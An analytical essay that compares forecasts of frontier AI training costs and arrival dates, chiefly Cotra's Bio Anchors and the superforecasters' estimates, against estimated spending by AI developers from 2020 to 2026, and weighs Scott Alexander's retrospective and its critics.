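Todd's conclusion fits the wider range well. The yearly chance of AI arriving falls by more than half in 2031 and stays low, so if it hasn't arrived by then, it will probably take many more years. With the narrower range, the chance drops but soon recovers, because developers are already close to the requirement. So a slowdown around 2030 can make a much later arrival likely only for someone who thinks the requirement could still be far away.

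Todd's own probabilities don't imply a large drop in the yearly chance of transformative AI before 2036. He gives roughly 40% to its arrival within the next few years, 30% to a medium scenario in which it arrives later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If the first period runs until the end of 2029, the yearly chance is about 15% until then and 11% from 2030 to 2035. If it runs until the end of 2030, the yearly chance rises slightly afterwards, from 11% to 13%. His 2025 version had only two scenarios, at about even odds, so adding a medium scenario weakens the claim that transformative AI will come either soon or much later. He warns that the percentages could easily shift by 25 points, which would be enough to produce a large drop.

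The AI Futures Project's numbers show a clearer slowdown. One of its modellers gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by the start of 2030 and 80% by the start of 2035. Counting from mid-2026, that is a chance of about 23% a year before 2030 and 13% a year from 2030 to 2035, given that it hasn't already happened. But the automated coder is an earlier milestone than AI that can do almost all cognitive work, and the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

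Todd takes seriously the objection to his argument that AI might pay for its own expansion. He estimates that the leading AI developers together earn about $100 billion a year and that their revenue has grown more than threefold a year since 2022. At that pace, it would reach about $10 trillion around 2030. With trillions in revenue, the industry could pay two or three times as much for electricity, which is a small part of the cost of running AI, and could fund many more chip factories. The chip manufacturer TSMC spent only about $150 billion on capital expenditure over the last five years.

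OpenAI doesn't seem to expect revenue growth like that. According to CNA, it expects about $105 billion in 2027, roughly three times its 2026 revenue. Its July plan projected $350 billion for 2030, which would mean growth of only about 1.5-fold a year after 2027. The two forecasts were made months apart, and OpenAI may have raised its 2030 figure since. Still, if OpenAI expected the industry to earn $10 trillion in 2030, it would hardly plan on receiving only 3.5% of it. Very high revenue in 2029 would also add little computing power before the early 2030s, because chip factories take years to build.

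Another reply is that new methods might keep progress going. Todd notes that a new method, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, has appeared every year or two, just as an older source of progress was running out. But he expects this to continue only while computing and research talent keep growing. If he is right, slower growth in these inputs would also make new methods rarer, which supports his conclusion.

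Some sceptics doubt that computing is the main constraint. AI may have to spend years gathering experience in real workplaces before it can do jobs with vague goals and slow feedback, or it may need better robots. In that case, the rapid growth before 2030 would raise the chance of early success less than Todd thinks. The slowdown would also lower the yearly chance of success less, because AI systems could keep gathering experience while computing grew slowly.

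## What was spent from 2020 to 2025, against the assumed paths

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the costs of 45 models, each among the ten largest by training computation when it was released. Those estimates are the source of the growth rate of 2.4-fold a year and the projection of a billion-dollar run by 2027. They end in 2023, but Epoch AI has since estimated the cost of a few later runs, including Grok 4's.

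### The costliest run of each year

The table lists the most expensive known training run finished by the end of each year. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in 2025, but it appears under 2024 because Epoch AI counts its cost in OpenAI's 2024 spending.

| Year | Run | Estimated cost | Source and measure | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | $4.6 million | Rental price, quoted by a team in the 2022 forecasting tournament | Amortised cost probably $1 million to $3 million |
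| 2021 | GPT-3 | $4.6 million | As above | A developer may have kept a costlier run secret |
| 2022 | GPT-4 | $40 million | Amortised, Cottier and colleagues | Perhaps $80 million at rental prices |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | $40 million | As above | Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million, may really have cost more |
| 2024 | GPT-4.5 | About $390 million | Rental price, from the middle of Epoch AI's ranges | $130 million to $1.2 billion |
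| 2025 | Grok 4 | $490 million | Rental price and amortised, Epoch AI | The amount of computation is partly a guess |

The record cost hardly changed until 2022, then rose about a hundredfold by 2025. Cottier's earlier study of 124 systems found no published system up to 2022 that had cost more than $3.3 million by his method, so the evidence for the flat start doesn't depend only on the figure for GPT-3.

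The cost of Google's models is the hardest to estimate, because Google doesn't sell the chips it trains them on. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a chip from the 2021 generation cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that an equivalent chip would sell for about $12,100 on the open market. They used a value in between, about $5,200. At the higher price, Gemini Ultra would have cost around $65 million, more than GPT-4. Excluding models trained on Google's chips left 22 models and raised the estimated growth rate from 2.4 to 3.0 times a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 3.7). Starting from GPT-4, costs growing at that rate would reach $1 billion per training run in early 2026 rather than at the start of 2027.

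Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million hours of Nvidia's H100 chips for Grok 4. It got a cost of $490 million both by applying rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour and by adding the chips' loss of value during the run to the cost of electricity. Both methods start from the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred largely from vague public statements by xAI, so an error in that number would affect both results. The number is at least feasible, because xAI's Colossus data centre had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s by February 2025, according to Epoch AI, and could have supplied 246 million hours in 51 days.

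Between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, the record cost of a training run grew 2.9-fold a year if GPT-4 cost $40 million, and 2.2-fold a year if it cost $80 million. The trend of 2.4-fold a year lies between these rates. If the record kept following that trend after Grok 4, it would have passed $1 billion in the spring of 2026, but nobody has published a cost estimate for a run that expensive.

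Industry leaders expected more spending. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and up to $10 billion within the following two years. Epoch AI's cost range for GPT-4.5 reaches $1 billion only near the top. Anthropic itself spent about $4.1 billion on all its R&D compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which was too little for a $10 billion run.

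### Cotra's markers and the superforecasters' $35 million

The next table sets the forecasts beside these estimates.

| Date | Forecast of the largest run | Estimated cost | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | Cotra, at least $20 million | $4.6 million | 4 times too high |
| End of 2021 | Cotra, at least $80 million | $4.6 million | 17 times too high |
| End of 2024 | Superforecasters, $35 million | $390 million | 11 times too low |
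| 2025 | Cotra, $1 billion | $490 million | 2 times too high |
| 2025 | Cotra's conservative forecast, $300 million | $490 million | 1.6 times too low |

Cotra's forecasts for the first two years were much too high, unless a developer secretly carried out a large training run. At the rental rates she used to price computation, GPT-4 cost about $80 million, so spending reached the amount she expected by the end of 2021 about a year late. By 2025 her forecast was within a factor of about two. American prices have risen by roughly a quarter since 2020, so Grok 4 cost about $400 million in the 2020 dollars she used, which is closer to her conservative forecast than to her main one.

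The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the world's largest AI experiment in 2024 was far too low. Even the lowest cost estimate for GPT-4.5 is nearly four times that median and almost twice the $70 million at the high end of their range. The median is close to the amortised cost of GPT-4, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 two years before the forecast date. MiniMax and Z.ai, the two small Chinese developers whose accounts Denain and Wu examined, each spent roughly $30 million on final runs in about a year, which is close to the superforecasters' median for the largest experiment.

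The two forecasts were much closer in accuracy on growth rates than on spending levels. From GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4.5 at the end of 2024, the cost of the largest run rose about 2.7-fold a year. Cotra had assumed fourfold annual growth, which was too high by a factor of 1.5. The superforecasters' median implied 1.6-fold annual growth from GPT-3's cost, which was too low by a factor of 1.7. Cotra's spending level for 2025 was more accurate than her growth rate because it was lower than that rate implied. At fourfold annual growth from her marker for 2021, the largest run would have cost more than $10 billion by mid-2025.

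Spending from 2020 to 2025 doesn't test the growth rates that matter most for the late dates, because Cotra's two-year doubling and the superforecasters' 8.4-year doubling both describe the decades after 2025.

### More computing, but not a larger final run

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, but its largest final training run did not grow nearly as much. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company's capacity rose from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025. Roughly half of that, about $8 billion, went to R&D, up from about $5 billion in 2024.

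A shortage of chips can hardly explain why GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 is about 185 million chip-hours. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied that in less than five days. In practice, a single run can't use chips spread over many sites, and half of the chips were serving users. Even so, OpenAI had the capacity for a much larger run and used it for other things.

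In March 2026, Denain and Wu found that final runs take only a minority of R&D compute spending, which suggests that OpenAI is not unusual. They compared each company's spending over a year with the models it released in a year starting one quarter later, since developers pay for a model's computing some months before they release it. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only computing bought from other companies, so the true share of final runs is probably below their estimate of 12.3%. Their figure for MiniMax without its video models is probably too low, because they removed the cost of training those models from the final runs but could not remove the research behind them from the total. The 90% confidence interval for that figure is 6.4% to 23.5%, which is still a minority.

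The finding also matters for what investors will pay for, because if most of the money goes into discovering which methods work, a competitor can wait, copy the successful ones and reach the same result for much less. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this and found little. Companies behind the frontier should be able to spend a larger share of their budget on final runs, and MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. If copying turns out to be cheap, leading developers will find it harder to earn back the cost of exploration, which could slow spending.

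Cottier and colleagues also estimated that the hardware used to develop GPT-4, including experiments, cost $90 million. Across the four models they studied, hardware made up 47% to 64% of development costs, and staff made up most of the rest. This implies that GPT-4 cost about $140 million to $190 million to develop, or 3.5 to 4.8 times the cost of its final training run. That ratio is within the range of 2 to 10 that Cotra expected for projects around 2040, and well below the 10 to 100 that she believed was normal in 2020. It supports her expectation only weakly, because Cottier and colleagues largely assumed the number of experiments, based on other models.

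On this broader measure, spending was close to what Cotra's path required. By her ratios for 2040, a project with a $1 billion final run in 2025 would have cost $2 billion to $10 billion in total. OpenAI spent $8 billion on R&D compute, which is within that range, so it could have paid for a billion-dollar run. It chose to spend more on experiments and post-training instead. So the forecast that developers could afford such a run by 2025 has held up better than the forecast that one of them would carry it out.

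### Capital expenditure and the 1% ceiling

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results that they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Epoch AI, which also counts Oracle, projected $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. The four companies' $410 billion was 1.3% of American GDP in 2025 (about $30.6 trillion), and the planned $725 billion is 2.3% of GDP in 2026 (about $32 trillion).

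Both shares are above 1%, but Cotra's ceiling applies to the cost of computing for one final run. The amounts for 2025 are very far apart:

| Spending in 2025 | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the four companies | $410 billion | 1.3% |
| Cotra's ceiling for one run | $306 billion | 1% |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | $16 billion | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's R&D compute spending | About $8 billion | 0.03% |
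| Final training run of Grok 4 | $0.49 billion | 0.0016% |

The largest known run would have to grow more than 600-fold to reach the ceiling. Some of the capital expenditure buys no present computing. Part of it pays for leases and power contracts that will provide capacity later, and part maintains existing systems (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026).

The cost of a single run would have stayed below the ceiling even if the four companies had spent all $410 billion on AI chips and used every chip for one nine-month run. By the amortisation formula of Cottier and colleagues, new chips lose value at a rate of about 32% a year, so the run would have used up about 24% of their price, which is $98 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. The same calculation with the spending planned for 2026 gives 0.5%. For one nine-month run to cost 1% of GDP, a developer would need new hardware worth about 4% of GDP.

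Capital expenditure is a better test of Davidson's path, on which the world's total spending on computing grows by a factor of at most 1.25 a year. The four companies plan to increase their capital expenditure by a factor of 1.8 in 2026. Davidson's measure also includes computing unrelated to AI, which grows more slowly, but the gap is large, and chip sales have also grown faster than his path.

### Whether growth had slowed by late 2026

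The newest figures show no slowdown in spending by the leading developers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on computing grew about fourfold a year, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year, in line with its plan to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's quarterly spending rose from around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to a reported $6 billion in the second.

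Some of this increase reflects higher prices. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% during the year because supply was tight. A developer that tripled its spending but paid 30% more for each hour would get only 2.3 times as many chip-hours. Developers with long contracts avoid some of the price increase, but Anthropic has also made expensive new deals, including one to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second. That is more than twice what it spent on all computing in 2025. Spending could therefore keep growing rapidly for a while after growth in computing has begun to slow.

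Capital expenditure was also on trend. The five companies that Epoch AI follows spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected from that trend. Spending rose 11% from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. That pace would give only about 52% growth a year, compared with the usual 70%, but the smaller rise is no sign of a slowdown because the trend projection already implied it.

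A slowdown is most likely to appear in chip supply, where the evidence is mixed. The possible recent slowing in new computing capacity is not statistically significant and may reflect the wait for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales as of the quarter that ended in July 2026, while Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter as in the second.

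Recent evidence is scarcest for the cost of the largest final training run, which most of the paths project. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in 2026, so the known record stopped growing in July 2025. If it had kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the largest run of November 2026 would have cost about $1.6 billion. Epoch AI has little information about the training of closed models after early 2025, so a run of that size could have taken place without outsiders being able to estimate its cost. The growth of the largest single data centres makes such a run plausible. But developers may instead have kept final runs small, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and public data can't yet show which happened.

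Cotra's path slows from fourfold growth to about 1.4-fold in 2025. Total computing budgets at OpenAI and Anthropic clearly did not slow like that, but spending on their final training runs may have. If spending on the largest run continues on the 2.4-fold trend from Grok 4, it will pass her forecast during 2027 and stay above it.

In August and September 2026, OpenAI announced pauses in training its most capable models for safety reasons. None of these spending paths includes safety pauses as a cause of slower growth. Growth could also slow for the usual commercial reasons. You and Bye find it natural to expect the developers' revenue to go from tripling each year to doubling, then to growing 50% and eventually 20% or 30%, as products mature and most potential customers already use them. Their figures up to August 2026 don't yet show this slowdown.

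### Spending compared with the other inputs

Lower spending than forecast should have made advanced AI arrive later than Cotra's model predicted, so it can't explain why her dates now look too late. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, mainly blames her estimate of algorithmic progress in his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compares the growth rates Cotra and Davidson assumed for spending, computation per dollar, the length of training runs and algorithmic efficiency with Epoch AI's data. Multiplied together, the assumed rates gave 3.6-fold growth in effective compute a year, while the data gave 10.7-fold. Algorithmic efficiency grew 3.0-fold a year in the data, against an assumed 1.3-fold, which accounts for a factor of 2.3 in the gap. The other three inputs together account for the remaining factor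 of 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency accounts for about 77% of the gap.

The error in algorithmic progress also compounds. Growth of 3.0-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold makes algorithms 65 times more efficient than forecast after five years. By comparison, the largest training run of 2025 cost about half of Cotra's main forecast.

She had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, or halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise directly for a system that nobody had built. Alexander attributes the error largely to the choice of task, since matching an old image classifier was an easy problem with few improvements left to find, while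 many remained at the frontier.

His verdict that Cotra was "pretty close" on spending needs qualifying. He says that she and Davidson ignored the growing length of training runs. But Cotra forecast the cost of a run, and a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs about twice as much. Her measure of spending therefore includes the length of runs.

The single rate of 3.6 also hides the slowdown in her model. With computation per dollar doubling every two and a half years and algorithms improving 1.3-fold a year, her spending path implies that effective compute grows 6.9-fold a year until 2025 and only 2.4-fold a year afterwards. The earlier rate is much closer to the observed 10.7. Spending has caused little of her error so far. But if the cost of the largest run keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, instead of the 1.41-fold she assumes after 2025, her spending input will be too low by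 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. That is nearly two thirds of the yearly error in algorithms (0.36).

Critics of the retrospective have mostly attacked other parts of the model. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that multiplying rough guesses works only when each guess is nearly right. With five guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of less than five. But if one guess has no connection to reality, neither does the result. It argues that Cotra's estimates of how much computation transformative AI needs have no such connection. One of them counts the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, most of them nematode worms. By the same standard, her spending forecast for 2025 was a good input, since it was off by about a factor of two.

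The reply also estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much as the last. It attributes AI's continued rapid improvement to greater use of test-time compute, the computation a model does while answering a question. If so, money spent on running models now buys some of the ability that once came only from larger training runs, and a spending path for training alone omits that money. OpenAI's even split between R&D and serving users in 2025 fits this view, although most of the half that went to serving users reflects the large number of customers.

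One commenter on the reply partly defended Cotra, arguing that test-time compute gave roughly two years of progress almost for free but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people to do the same work. It would then be a one-off gain, and long-run progress would still depend on training. The falling price of running models weakens this objection, because a method that costs more than a human worker today may cost less in a few years.

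David Schneider-Joseph raised a further criticism in a comment that Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had guessed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this on comparisons between human technology and nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, however good AI algorithms were at the time. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it. If Schneider-Joseph is right, the model's starting point was poorly grounded, and even a perfect spending forecast would not have corrected its predicted dates.
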